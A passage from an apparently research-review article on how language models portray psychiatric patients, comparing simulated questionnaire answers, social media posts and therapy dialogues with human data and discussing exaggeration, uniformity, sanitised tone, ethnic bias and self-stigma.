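Software could often tell simulated forms from real ones by the item scores alone. The paper reports how well it did as an AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On the PHQ-9, the AUC was 0.68 to 0.86 for telling models from real people, compared with 0.56 for telling two surveys of real people apart. When the software could weigh each possible answer to an item separately, it distinguished models from people almost perfectly.

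The study's clinical sample suggests that real patients are no more alike than the members of the public surveyed by NHANES. The sample consists of 2,359 depressed adults aged 60 or over in rural China, who filled in the PHQ-9 on entering a treatment trial. Only 2.5% of them had all nine symptoms, compared with 5.0% of NHANES respondents with the same total scores. The models' answers were 3.2 to 8.2 times less varied than those of these patients.

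The models under-reported some symptoms. On the questionnaire about bodily symptoms, they reported fainting on 21% of forms, compared with 76% for real respondents with the same total scores. On the questionnaire about obsessions and compulsions, they reported hoarding too rarely. Both results fit the hypothesis, because most people don't associate fainting or hoarding with those conditions. Simulated patients report well-known symptoms too consistently and unexpected ones too rarely, which is stereotyping in the neutral sense of the word.

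### Symptoms that go together

Among real people with the same PHQ-9 total, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired, and those who concentrate poorly tend to have milder mood symptoms. Both patterns were weaker in the models' answers. The team scored how closely each group's combinations of symptoms matched those in NHANES as a whole, with 1 as a perfect match. Samples of real people scored 0.53 to 0.77, and the models scored 0.13 to 0.61.

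Adding random variation to the models' answers does not make the forms realistic. When the researchers moved the answers up or down at random until the forms were as varied as real ones, the match with real combinations of symptoms fell to between 0.01 and 0.12, because random changes separate symptoms that usually occur together.

Shen and Han (2026) reached a related result in *The Reliability Illusion in Synthetic Patients*. According to *The Average Patient*, they gave four open-weight models (models anyone can download) personas of differing severity and compared their answers on the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, with American survey data. The simulated answers were highly consistent with one another. In a human sample, such consistency suggests that the items measure the same thing, but a model can produce it by giving nearly the same answer to every item.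 On most PHQ-9 items, simulated and real respondents with the same total score gave different average answers, so the same total does not describe the same mixture of symptoms in both groups.

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* reports a similar result for another depression questionnaire, the CES-D. Four models answered it as people of different demographic groups. Some items worked differently for simulated men and women, but the differences didn't match those between real men and women.

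### Patients who are too ill

Simulated patients also report more severe symptoms than their instructions imply. In *The Average Patient*, patients assigned mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression had median total scores of 12, 17, 21 and 25, respectively. The first three medians are above the score range for the assigned severity. When the prompt had no warning about exaggeration, 61 to 100% of each model's forms for those three severities scored above the range.

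Part of this excess could come from models reading "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually implies a total of at least 10. To check, the team removed the severity word and described only the effects on the person's daily life. With the description for mild depression, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 still scored above the mild band on 98% and 94% of forms. The team matched the descriptions to the bands by its own judgement, but a misread label is unlikely to explain the whole excess.

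The models especially exaggerated suicidal thoughts. With the one-line persona, the seven models examined most closely marked suicidal thoughts on 84 to 100% of forms with total scores of 15 to 24, while 42% of real respondents in that range reported them.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, could measure exaggeration more directly because they knew the actual patients' scores. They used five published case reports of women with eating disorders, each of which included the woman's score on the EDE-Q, a 28-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. They removed the scores and gave the rest of each report to six models, which wrote about the woman's eating in the first person and then filled in the questionnaire, 50 times per case in most conditions.

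| Case | Patient's real score | Average simulated score | Simulated dietary restraint | Simulated concern about body shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 5.31 | 5.27 | 5.48 |
| Anorexia with bingeing and purging | 4.30 | 5.48 | 5.42 | 5.65 |
| Binge eating with night eating | 3.60 | 5.36 | 5.10 | 5.64 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 4.98 | 3.44 | 5.61 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.92 | 4.67 | 5.32 |

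The real scores span 2.6 points, but the simulated averages span only about 0.6. Models portrayed the most severe case accurately and made the others nearly as severe, a pattern Haase and colleagues call the "missing middle". Averaged over the five cases, each model's scores were too high, by 0.7 to 1.8 points depending on the model.

The last two columns show that the excess comes from concern about body shape, which stayed near the maximum for every patient. The models did adjust dietary restraint, which is a behaviour, to the case, so the woman who binged without restricting her food scored much lower on it. The models seem to assume that anyone with an eating disorder is extremely unhappy with her body, a common belief that is clinically wrong for moderate cases.

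Longer conversations did not reduce the exaggeration, and the scores of four of the five models tested rose slightly further over nine exchanges with a neutral listener. Three of the six models also rated the simulated patients based only on what they had said, without seeing the persona prompt, and gave them symptom scores almost as high as the patients had given themselves. The patients therefore exaggerated their symptoms in what they said as well as on the questionnaires.

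The comparison includes only five patients, all women, and each real score comes from a single occasion. But four of the models also played a young woman without an eating disorder, and they could produce low scores for that role, with averages between 0.00 and 0.27. A general habit of agreeing with symptoms would have raised those scores too.

### Whether any actor would do the same

Haase and colleagues did not test human actors, so their study can't rule out that anyone playing a patient would exaggerate. *The Average Patient* offers some evidence on this from an existing study of students who faked an injury.

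The students filled in the PCL-5, which lists 20 post-traumatic symptoms rated from 0 to 4. Sixty-nine had been injured, most of them psychologically. Another 46 were uninjured and answered honestly. The remaining 39 were also uninjured, but the researchers asked them to imagine that their university was offering injured students a tuition deduction, that they wanted it, and that "no one would ever find out" if they lied.

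People who invent an illness evidently still leave some symptoms out, since these feigners answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.03). For the honest, uninjured students, the ratio was 0.99. For the 17 models, each playing a genuinely injured student, it was at most 0.37, and for most of them it was below 0.20.

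The team also had the models play the feigner. Fifteen of the 17 then had higher total scores and gave more "extremely" answers than when they played the genuine patient, whereas the human feigners had not scored higher than the injured students. The instruction to fake an illness seems to have led the models to exaggerate its symptoms.

This is the best evidence that the uniformity comes from the models rather than from role-play itself, but it comes from one small study of students. Feigners also chose their own injuries and could draw on their own bad weeks. In a separate test, software could pick out 16 of the 17 models but could not tell feigners from injured students. That test had little statistical power, since each model's forms matched only 14 to 24 different injured students.

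### Simulated populations

The persona prompts described so far all included a diagnosis or an injury. Those in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) gave only race, gender identity, income and relationship status, in 120 combinations, and told the models to answer as was statistically likely for such a person in the United States. Four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) answered 30 times for each combination under each of two wordings, one resembling a clinician's intake form and the other a person's description of themselves. Keough compared the resulting 28,800 responses with PHQ-8 averages from NHANES.

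Personas in every group with a reliable human benchmark scored as more depressed than that benchmark, by 2.8 points for people on high incomes and up to 5.5 for people on low ones. Among the cisgender personas, to which Keough restricted these comparisons, 18.2% reached the treatment threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of American adults. Yet none of their 14,400 forms scored 20 or more, the most severe range, which includes about one adult in 170.

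The simulations also changed the differences between groups. In the survey, Black adults scored an average of 0.33 points higher than white adults, and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher. In the simulations, both gaps were indistinguishable from zero on average, though two models shrank the gap between Black and white adults and two reversed it. A researcher who used such data to look for racial disparities in depression could conclude that there were none. The simulations more than doubled the gap between people with low and high incomes, from 2.02 points to 4.75.

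The cases looked sound individually. A diagnosis of major depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated forms with totals of 10 or more had at least one of these on more than half the days. Clinicians judging patients one at a time, as those who rated Patient-Ψ did, would not see what was wrong with the simulated population.

Keough notes that NHANES interviewers mostly asked the questions aloud, and that people admit more when they fill in a form themselves. In the 2021–2023 survey, which people completed themselves on a computer, the human average was higher and every gap shrank by about a point, but none closed. The prompt also described a clinical simulation, so the models may have been simulating people at a doctor's surgery. Compared with a rough estimate for primary-care patients, the models' average excess falls from 4.0 points to about 1.4 to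 2.4. The study tested four cheap models at their default settings, and these do not represent language models in general.

Each demographic combination also had only one vignette, answered repeatedly, so the study cannot show whether simulated people vary less than real ones, and Keough does not claim that it does. Two responses to the same prompt fell into different severity bands about a third of the time, but their totals typically differed by less than 2 points. A difference that small can be enough to cross a band boundary, so this finding does not contradict the uniformity in *The Average Patient*.

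### What makes simulated patients more varied

*The Average Patient* tested whether a better prompt would help, trying several on seven models along with personas from two published simulators. TalkDep has 12 detailed patients, written with clinical psychologists. CACTUS has hundreds of intake forms for counselling clients, and the study used 400 of them. The table gives the median over the seven models. Variation is relative to real respondents with the same total scores, and the last column is the AUC, where 0.5 would mean that software could not tell the simulated forms from real ones.

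| What the model was given | Variation | Totals in the intended band | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line persona | 16% | 39% | 0.81 |
| The same, with a reminder that people differ | 29% | 48% | 0.84 |
| The same, with a short biography | 23% | 47% | 0.80 |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% | 68% | 0.69 |
| Five real answer sheets from the intended band | 48% | 83% | 0.68 |
| TalkDep persona | 41% | – | 0.86 |
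| CACTUS intake form | 39% | – | 0.88 |
| CACTUS form with the client's typical thoughts | 37% | – | 0.91 |

Biographies helped surprisingly little. They gave a name, an age, a job and a source of stress but no symptoms, and these details hardly affected how the models filled in the form. Real answer sheets helped most, presumably because they show that some depressed people leave several items at zero.

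The published personas made the completed questionnaires more varied but no more realistic. All 17 models answered for the 400 CACTUS clients, and only 43 to 68% of their questionnaires were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% for real respondents. TalkDep describes four key symptoms for each patient. The models mainly reported those four in the mildest cases, but in moderate and severe cases they usually added most of the other symptoms on the questionnaire.

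Haase and colleagues found something similar when they compared prompts containing full case histories with prompts giving only a diagnosis, age, body mass index and frequency of behaviours such as bingeing. The choice of prompt accounted for only 1% of the variation in scores, compared with 49% for the choice of model.

Larger models did not give more varied answers. GPT-4.1 was less varied than its two smaller versions, and GPT-5.2 was the least varied of all 17 models on the PHQ-9. Some models matched the intended severity much more accurately when they could reason before answering. GPT-5-mini put 52% of its totals in the intended band without reasoning and 98 or 99% with it. But at every setting, at least 87% of its forms with totals of 15 to 24 still included all nine symptoms. Across 52 combinations of model, prompt and setting, none produced more than 57% of the variation in real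 responses. Correcting exaggerated severity can therefore leave the symptoms too uniform.

Taking the choice of symptoms away from the model worked better. The team ran written interviews in which a script covered the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, the simulated patient answered in a few sentences, and a different model rated the transcript. Patients whose prompts specified only a severity were nearly identical. Raters found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in 97.5 to 100% of them. Other patients received a real NHANES respondent's nine answers as private background, which the model had to put into words. These interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variation in the NHANES profiles.

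Wording partly explains the loss of the remainder. Five graduate students without clinical training read 64 transcripts. When a profile listed a symptom for "several days", they rated it as more frequent than that in 75% of cases. For example, a real person's few nights of bad sleep could come across in the simulation as sleeping badly most of the time. The model used as a rater overrated such symptoms in 91% of cases.

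Developers who can't use real people's answers could draw profiles from a statistical model fitted to survey data. In the team's tests, these profiles varied as much as real ones, but their symptoms did not form the usual clusters.

### Scoring an assessment agent

The uniformity also distorts tests of other software. *The Average Patient* treats its interviewer and rater together as an assessment agent, a program that interviews patients and works out their symptoms and severity. The paper measures how well this agent does on different kinds of simulated patient.

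With patients based on real profiles, about 19% of the first eight symptoms were absent. The agent correctly judged whether a symptom was present 96 to 98% of the time. An agent that reported every symptom in every patient would have been right about 81% of the time, so the test can distinguish a good agent from a useless one. With patients who had only a stated severity, at most 0.3% of symptoms were absent, so an agent that reported every symptom would have scored almost perfectly.

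The agent placed 42 to 61% of the patients with real profiles in the correct severity band, but only 20 to 26% of those with a stated severity. Much of the error in the second group arose because the patients described more illness than their prompts specified, though a developer who saw the lower figure would probably conclude that the agent overdiagnoses. The student raters, who knew nothing about the prompts, showed a similar gap, placing 56% and 35% in the correct band.

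In a related experiment, the researchers trained a simple program to predict suicidal thoughts from the other eight answers. When trained on simulated patients, it predicted such thoughts in 73 to 99% of people whose eight answers totaled 15 or more. The true figure in the survey was 38.5 to 57.5%.

The researchers used their own agent and a fixed interview script. They ran the TalkDep and CACTUS personas without the software that normally manages those patients' conversations, so the complete simulators might do better.

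### How much of this is stigma

The evidence for stereotyped portrayal is strong, covering several kinds of illness and many models, with large human samples for comparison. At a given level of severity, simulated patients have nearly all of the expected symptoms, and they differ from one another far less than real people do.

The uniformity may have nothing to do with mental illness. *Plausible but Not Valid* found the same fault in 37 models that answered a Lithuanian questionnaire about working life. Their answers were too consistent and varied too little, and a simple statistical simulation with no language model reproduced the spread and correlation of answers better than any of them. Models may well fill in any questionnaire as a typical member of the group they are simulating, perhaps as a side effect of instruction tuning.

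The exaggeration looks more specific to illness. In Haase's study, the same models gave a healthy woman scores near zero and a moderately ill woman scores near the maximum, so they seem to represent health and severe illness clearly but little in between. Keough's results fit this explanation less well, because those personas had no diagnosis and still scored as too depressed, though the prompt did put them in a clinical setting.

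Neither fault amounts to stigma on its own. A stigmatising portrayal presents someone as blameworthy, dangerous, incompetent or of less worth because of the illness, and symptom questionnaires do not measure any of these. The closest item on the PHQ-9 asks about feeling bad about oneself. A high score on it means that the patient feels like a failure, a common symptom of depression. It does not mean that the patient is ashamed of being depressed, let alone that the model has portrayed depressed people as failures. The excess of suicidal thoughts makes simulated patients seem more at risk than real ones, but not more dangerous to others.

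If the warehouse worker scored 2 on all nine items, his form would describe him poorly, but it would not show whether the model attributed his missed shifts to laziness. The portrayal could also be sanitised even if the form listed every symptom, because a simulated patient can report them all and still talk about them calmly, without the resentment or the lie to his manager.

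## Generated personal accounts compared with human writing

In a questionnaire, the questions determine what a simulated patient talks about. To see what a model includes without those prompts, researchers ask it for something longer, such as a social media post or the patient's side of a therapy session. They then compare the text either with the writing of real people in the same position or with what the model writes when the prompt doesn't mention the condition. Comparison with human writing can show that a portrayal is inaccurate. Removing the condition from the prompt shows how much the label changes the text, but not whether the change is wrong, because depression, for example, does affect what people write about.

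### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) examines generated text for caricature. It counts a response as a caricature if it differs recognisably from the response of an unspecified person (individuation) and the difference consists of features typical of the portrayed group, at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). For example, GPT-4 kept to the topic when it discussed computers and electronics as "a person", but wrote mainly about LGBTQ+ identity and activism when it played a nonbinary person.

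To test a depressed persona on football, for example, a researcher would collect 100 answers to each of three prompts: a person with depression on football, an unspecified person on football, and a person with depression with no subject given. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Using 80% of the football answers, a classifier learns to distinguish the depressed persona from the unspecified one, then guesses which persona gave each of the remaining answers. If it is right only about half the time, the two sets are indistinguishable and the test ends. High accuracy alone isn't a fault, since people with depression may really talk about football differently.

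The next step finds the words that are significantly more common when the depressed persona has no subject, perhaps "tired" and "therapy", and those more common when the unspecified person discusses football, perhaps "goal" and "season". Each word gets an embedding from the sentences it occurs in. Subtracting the average for the football words from the average for the depression words gives a direction, V, that runs from football towards depression. The cosine similarity between an answer and V, a number from −1 to 1, rises as the answer moves in that direction. If c is the average similarity for a batch of answers, then

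exaggeration = (c_target − c_topic) / (c_persona − c_topic)

where "target" is the depressed person on football, "topic" is the unspecified person on football, and "persona" is the depressed person with no subject. At 0, the depressed persona keeps to football as well as anyone. At 1, it talks about depression as much as if nobody had mentioned football. With invented similarities of 0.20 for the target, −0.10 for the topic and 0.30 for the persona, the score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

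GPT-4 caricatured political groups and marginalised ethnic groups most, especially on broad, uncontroversial subjects. *Shachi* (2025) repeated the method with GPT-3.5 and 15 personas in about 20 minutes, but nobody seems to have tried it on psychiatric diagnoses. It would suit questions about football or holidays better than a therapy session, where the subject is the depression itself, because the two ends of V would nearly coincide and the formula would divide by a number close to zero. The method also uses no human text, so a high score shows that a model's output focuses on the illness, but not that real people would focus on it less.

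### Insiders and outsiders

People caricature one another too, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, used this to test whether models portray a group as its members do or as outsiders imagine it. They recruited 3,200 people to answer open questions, either as themselves or as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models then answered as members of the same 16 groups, and the researchers measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

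Two of the groups had a disability, one impaired vision and the other ADD or ADHD, so ADHD is the only psychiatric diagnosis in the study. The models used were from 2023.

When asked what life is like for people with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). Asked about immigration in this role, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border properly. A sighted person might imagine a blind person thinking this way. The answer is also a caricature in Cheng's sense, because it focuses on the disability instead of immigration. ADHD was not among the groups for which the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in most comparisons, so the finding may not extend to mental illness. The researchers suspect that models imitate outsiders when outsiders write most of the text that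 names a group. If so, models playing people with mental illness could imitate either outsiders or people with the illness, since journalists write about schizophrenia and many depressed people write about themselves.

The second fault they describe is flattening, the loss of differences within a group. Training favours the most likely text, so the answers cluster around the typical view, as the simulated questionnaires did around the typical symptoms. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent, helped somewhat. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre also moved some answers closer to the insiders'. But no name signals depression, so this remedy isn't available for simulated patients.

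### Posts on social media

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) did include depression. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B to imagine being a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. Newer models have since surpassed all three. In each post, the model had to introduce itself and then do one of six things, such as share the day's emotions or ask the community a question. Each model wrote 360 posts, 60 of them as a person with depression. For comparison, the researchers collected about 1,250 Reddit posts by people who said they had a disability, including 204 from the forum r/depression.

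| Author of the posts | Negative overall | Signs of moderate depression | Signs of severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.6% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3–3.6% | 0.3% (one post) | 0% |
| Reddit users | 53.1% | 26.3% | 20.4% |

The first column comes from VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words in a text, and the other two come from a model trained to detect depression in social media posts. The percentages pool all six conditions, but the depressed personas can't have been much gloomier than the rest. Even if they wrote all 13 of Gemini's negative posts, their other 47 posts were positive.

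One of Mixtral's posts as a person with depression mentions days when it is hard to get out of bed and sudden waves of hopelessness. It then turns to self-care, the resilience of the human spirit and the writer's commitment to a meaningful life. The post describes symptoms but does not read as if the writer was having them that day. Bombieri and colleagues found this progression from challenge through growth to acceptance in many of the generated posts, whereas Reddit users often described exhaustion and saw no end to it.

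The vocabulary differed in the same way. "Journey", "grateful", "proud" and "community" were typical of the models, while "job", "pain", "doctor", "money" and "hate" were typical of the Reddit users. The models favoured the noun "depression", while Reddit users were more likely to write "depressed". Even the word "stigma" was more typical of the models. One of their characters hopes to reduce stigma by speaking openly.

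The generated posts were almost as cheerful when the prompt mentioned no disability, so the optimism is not limited to disabled characters. Characters with no stated disability described pleasant days with yoga, a hike or homemade pasta, and talked more about careers and outings, while disabled characters talked more about inclusion, strength and struggle. The disabled characters' posts also contained more words for sadness and fewer for joy, though not enough to make the overall tone negative.

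These portrayals are sanitised, and they are also stereotyped because the characters keep overcoming difficulties. They don't present anyone as dangerous or to blame. Critics call such stories "inspiration porn" because they use disabled people to motivate everyone else. A flattering stereotype can also exist alongside exclusion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, note that people describe children with Down syndrome as cheerful and affectionate but hesitate to have them in ordinary classrooms.

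### Depressed patients in conversation

Unlike someone writing a post, a patient in therapy has to respond to another person for an hour. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared simulated conversations about depression with human ones. They took a profile of the speaker from each human conversation and gave it to a simulator, which then talked for up to 16 turns with a language model playing the therapist. They tested seven models in each of two frameworks, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into rules and checks the simulated patient's replies against them.

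The simulated patients recovered too fast compared with the human speakers. Another model sorted the messages by whether the speaker was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing a change of outlook. At each of the 16 turns, more than 40% of the human speakers were still stuck, while the simulated patients began to move on at about the third turn. The simulated patients' early messages were mostly negative, but positive ones were increasing rapidly by the fourth turn. Almost none of their messages after the opening were neutral, whereas 30 to 50% of the human messages were neutral at any point.

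The simulated patients also wrote longer messages, averaging between 64 and 319 words depending on the simulator, compared with 18 for the humans. To measure how varied the vocabulary was, Hoang and colleagues counted how many words a speaker used, on average, before repetition lowered the share of different words to 72%. Most simulated patients scored higher than the human speakers and much closer to one another, so the simulations flattened differences in style too.

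The team also counted words associated with depression: absolute terms such as "always" and "never", words for low mood, and hesitations. These appeared in a larger share of the simulated patients' messages than of the human ones, but at a lower rate per thousand words. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the simulators keep showing signs of depression throughout the conversation, but message length alone could produce much of this pattern. If such words made up 3% of human speech and 1.5% of simulated speech, and occurred at random, an 18-word human message would contain at least one about 42% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁸), and a 100-word simulated message about 78% (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰).

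The framework mattered more than model size. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the human conversations, Patient-Ψ running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored highest, at 62, while Roleplay-doh on the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored lowest, at 33. Patient-Ψ did better with six of the seven models, and the seventh was nearly a tie.

Twenty mental-health professionals read pairs of simulated excerpts and chose the more lifelike. The majority chose the excerpt from the higher-ranked simulator in 92% of pairs, though Hoang and colleagues paired only simulators ranked at least four places apart. The professionals complained of simulated patients who told a "coherent story", understood themselves too well and proposed their own coping strategies. They preferred shorter, more hesitant replies. Clinicians had made a similar complaint about patients simulated with a two-sentence prompt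 in the Patient-Ψ study, so a more elaborate prompt has evidently not solved the problem.

### The same patient with a different background

*Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had models write as the psychiatrist, whereas the work discussed so far concerns characters who speak in the first person. The study combined ages, diagnoses, treatments and other details into 12,960 patient stories. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, wrote four documents about each story, such as a referral letter or a care plan. Each story had three versions that differed only in whether the patient was White British, Afro-Caribbean or first-generation Afro-Caribbean.

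Because there are two Afro-Caribbean versions for each White British one, the table halves the published Afro-Caribbean counts.

| Word and model | Mentions, White British | Mentions, Afro-Caribbean (average of two versions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marijuana", Llama | 25 | 595 | 24 |
| "Cocaine", Llama | 259 | 929 | 3.6 |
| "Marijuana", Mistral | 26 | 39 | 1.5 |

None of the stories mentioned drugs, so Llama introduced them, and only ethnicity could explain the difference. This comes closer to a stigmatising portrayal than anything in the generated posts. But each version accounts for 17,280 documents per model, so at most about 5% of Llama's Afro-Caribbean records mention cocaine, and some of those mentions may be denials, which psychiatrists routinely record. Llama also used the word "cannabis" more than three times as often as "marijuana", but Sharoff and colleagues don't break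 that count down by ethnicity. They also didn't generate records for patients without a mental illness. Llama might add cocaine just as often to the notes of an Afro-Caribbean man with a broken leg, in which case the prejudice would be purely racial.

A similar bias can enter a simulated patient at two points, when a model writes the case and when it plays the part. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint that separated the two. The preprint covers screening for PrEP (a drug that prevents HIV infection) rather than mental illness. The researchers varied six demographic characteristics in 216 combinations and ran 4,320 conversations with fixed questions. The cases included anal sex for 100% of the gay men, 83% of the bisexual men and 3% of the heterosexual men. Some difference is realistic, but a student who practised on these patients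 would never meet a gay man without that risk factor.

The model made women heavier drinkers in the cases it wrote and then played them as lighter drinkers in conversation, so the two errors cancelled out. An educator who checked only the conversations would have missed both errors. The same could happen with depression if a model based a patient's history on a stereotype and then softened it when playing the patient.

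Newer models that reason before answering don't necessarily avoid the problem. According to Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, DeepSeek-R1 based the demographics of invented patients on which groups people associate with a disease, without using figures on how common the disease is in each group.

### How good the human texts are

Most of the evidence that these portrayals are sanitised relies on Reddit posts and the conversations used in PSI-Bench, and neither is a representative sample of what people with depression say.

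Posts on r/depression over-represent bad days because users choose when to post. Someone who has had a good month has little reason to write about it there, while someone who can't tell their family that they want to die may tell strangers. The forum's anonymity also makes it a poor match for the prompt used by Bombieri and colleagues, which asked for a social media post in which the writer introduces themselves. Many people would write such a post for friends and colleagues, and a real person with depression might well sound brave and grateful in it. Words such as "share" and "community" may be typical of the models' posts partly because they suit introductions. The study also has no Reddit posts by people without disabilities, so it can't show how much of the gloom comes from disability and how much from Reddit.

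The software also introduces errors. It would rate "My friends have been great and I love them. I still can't answer the phone" as positive because of its vocabulary, and might rate a plain account of a successful cancer operation as negative. It rated only two of the 1,250 Reddit posts as neutral, which is implausible for everyday writing. The depression detector is also questionable. It found signs of depression in about 583 Reddit posts, but only 204 of the 1,250 posts came from r/depression, so at least 65% of those it flagged came from other forums. Some of those writers were surely depressed, but the detector may also flag any sufficiently unhappy complaint.

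None of this is likely to reverse the result. A few misread sentences could not explain the gap between 53% and less than 4% negative posts, and the difference is just as clear in the published excerpts. The exact size of the gap means little, though, because a different forum or prompt would change it.

Another weakness of the PSI-Bench conversations is that they come from crowd workers and actors, because privacy rules make real therapy sessions unavailable. Eighteen words is normal for a typed chat message, but a patient speaking aloud may talk for several minutes, so the simulated patients' long replies may be more realistic than they look. Their early recovery is harder to dismiss, because the professionals noticed the premature coping strategies without seeing the human conversations. But the professionals compared simulations only with one another, so we can't tell from their choices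 how far the best one is from a real patient.

### Too cheerful and too ill

Simulated patients report more severe illness on questionnaires than their prompts specify, but simulated people with depression write posts that a depression detector classifies as healthy. Both results could be correct, but the difference needs explaining.

GPT-4o-mini wrote posts with no detectable sign of depression, yet its questionnaire answers were too severe in both *The Average Patient* and the study by Keough. The age of the models therefore does not explain the difference between posts and questionnaires.

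A difference between general identities and clinical labels also doesn't explain why the posts are cheerful while the scores are inflated. The cheerful posts came from the wording "a person with depression", which is very close to the one-line personas that produced the inflated scores. The contrast remains when the prompt includes no diagnosis. Keough's personas had none and still scored too high, while the unspecified people in *Shiny Stories* were nearly always happy.

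The rest of the persona's wording does matter within a single task. In Keough's study, demographic details accounted for 70% of the variation between the average scores, and the choice of model for only 1.5%. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, changed only the nationality and language of 12 depressed personas and had other models judge which of two patients was more depressed. GPT-4o-mini's judgements were 95% correct in English and 86% in Mandarin, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 84% in English to 45% in Bengali. The patients may have been portrayed differently in the other languages, or the judges may read those languages less well, and the design can't separate the two explanations. Neither study suggests that changing the wording turns a patient who is portrayed as too ill into a cheerful one.

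The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. A questionnaire covers only symptoms, while a social media introduction gives the writer a reason to make a good impression. The simulated eating-disorder patients in Haase's study exaggerated their symptoms in free text too, so the contrast is not simply between forms and prose. They had been asked to describe their eating, which brings up symptoms much as a questionnaire does.

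The human comparison groups also differed. Researchers compared the generated questionnaire answers mostly with surveys of the general public, in which few people are severely ill, and the generated posts with those on forums where people go to talk about their troubles. A moderately unhappy character could seem too ill compared with the survey respondents and too cheerful compared with the forum users. This can't explain all the results, because characters still reported more suicidal thoughts than people with the same total score, and GPT-4o-mini's depressed characters did not sound even moderately unhappy.

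Much of the conflict disappears if symptoms and tone are separate. Mixtral's depressed character would presumably report low mood, tiredness and hopelessness on a questionnaire, yet its post reads like a talk on wellbeing. The patients in PSI-Bench mentioned their depression repeatedly but soon became optimistic. Models may well give a character too many symptoms and too much composure at once, and a single "negativity" score would hide both errors by averaging them.

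Studies so far have varied the task, the persona and the human reference all at once. A fairly inexpensive study could instead have one model, with one persona, write an introduction, post anonymously to a support forum and fill in the PHQ-9. People with depression would do the same three tasks, and readers who didn't know which texts were human would rate the symptoms and the tone separately.

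## Whether simulated patients show self-stigma as real patients do

The cheerful posts and quick recoveries leave out the shame many real patients feel about being ill. Some patients hide their symptoms because of it, and others blame themselves for having them. A model is therefore inaccurate if its patients never do either, or if all of them are ashamed. *Self-stigma in serious mental illness and autism spectrum disorder* found elevated self-stigma in 31.3% of a French group of people in psychiatric rehabilitation, ranging from 22.2% of those with autism to 43.8% of those with borderline personality disorder. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of stigma among patients with schizophrenia*, pooled 14 studies and estimated a prevalence of 75.3%, though their figure covers stigma in general. A realistic rate of shame depends on which patients the model simulates and how researchers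 measure it.

### The four stages

Corrigan divides self-stigma into four stages. A person first learns that others look down on people with mental illness (awareness), then comes to believe that those others are right (agreement), then applies the belief to themselves (application), and finally loses self-esteem (harm). *Applying Corrigan’s progressive model of self-stigma to people with depression* (Göpfert, Conrad von Heydendorff and colleagues, 2019) measured the first three stages in 550 German-speaking adults who had had depression. It used the Self-Stigma of Mental Illness Scale (SSMIS), which runs from 1 ("I strongly disagree") to 9 ("I strongly agree"). The table shows the warehouse worker at each of the four stages.

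| Stage | The warehouse worker's thought | Wording on the SSMIS | Average answer of real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | "People think depression's an excuse not to work." | "I think the public believes most persons with mental illness are…" | 5.3 |
| Agreement | "They've got a point. Most people who go off with it could cope if they tried." | "I think most persons with mental illness are…" | 2.4 |
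| Application | "I've gone off with it, so I'm a shirker too." | "Because I have a mental illness, I am…" | 2.7 |
| Harm | "I'm no use to anyone. Why bother asking for my shifts back?" | Replaced by a separate self-esteem questionnaire | – |

The typical participant knew about the prejudice and mostly rejected it. A second sample of 180 patients from a psychiatric clinic gave similar answers. People who scored high on one stage tended to score high on the next, as the model predicts, but a survey done at a single time can't show that one stage leads to another. Harm is also hard to separate from depression, since low self-esteem is part of the illness. In an earlier study by Corrigan's team, the first three stages explained none of the differences in harm once the researchers accounted for how depressed people were.

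A person can hide an illness without getting past the first stage. The warehouse worker may lie about his back as a precaution, because he considers depression an ordinary illness but expects his supervisor to disagree, or he may lie out of self-stigma, because he thinks he is a shirker. The transcript of the phone call would be the same either way, so self-stigma is difficult to find in dialogue, whether a person or a model produced it.

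### A patient instructed to be ashamed

The simplest way to simulate self-stigma is to put it in the persona prompt. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Breaking the Stigma! Unobtrusively Probe Symptoms in Depression Disorder Diagnosis Dialogue* to test UPSD⁴, an interviewing program that asks about depression indirectly. It might ask whether things have ever felt like too much instead of asking whether the patient has considered suicide. The team needed simulated patients who were reluctant to answer blunt questions in order to test whether tactful ones helped.

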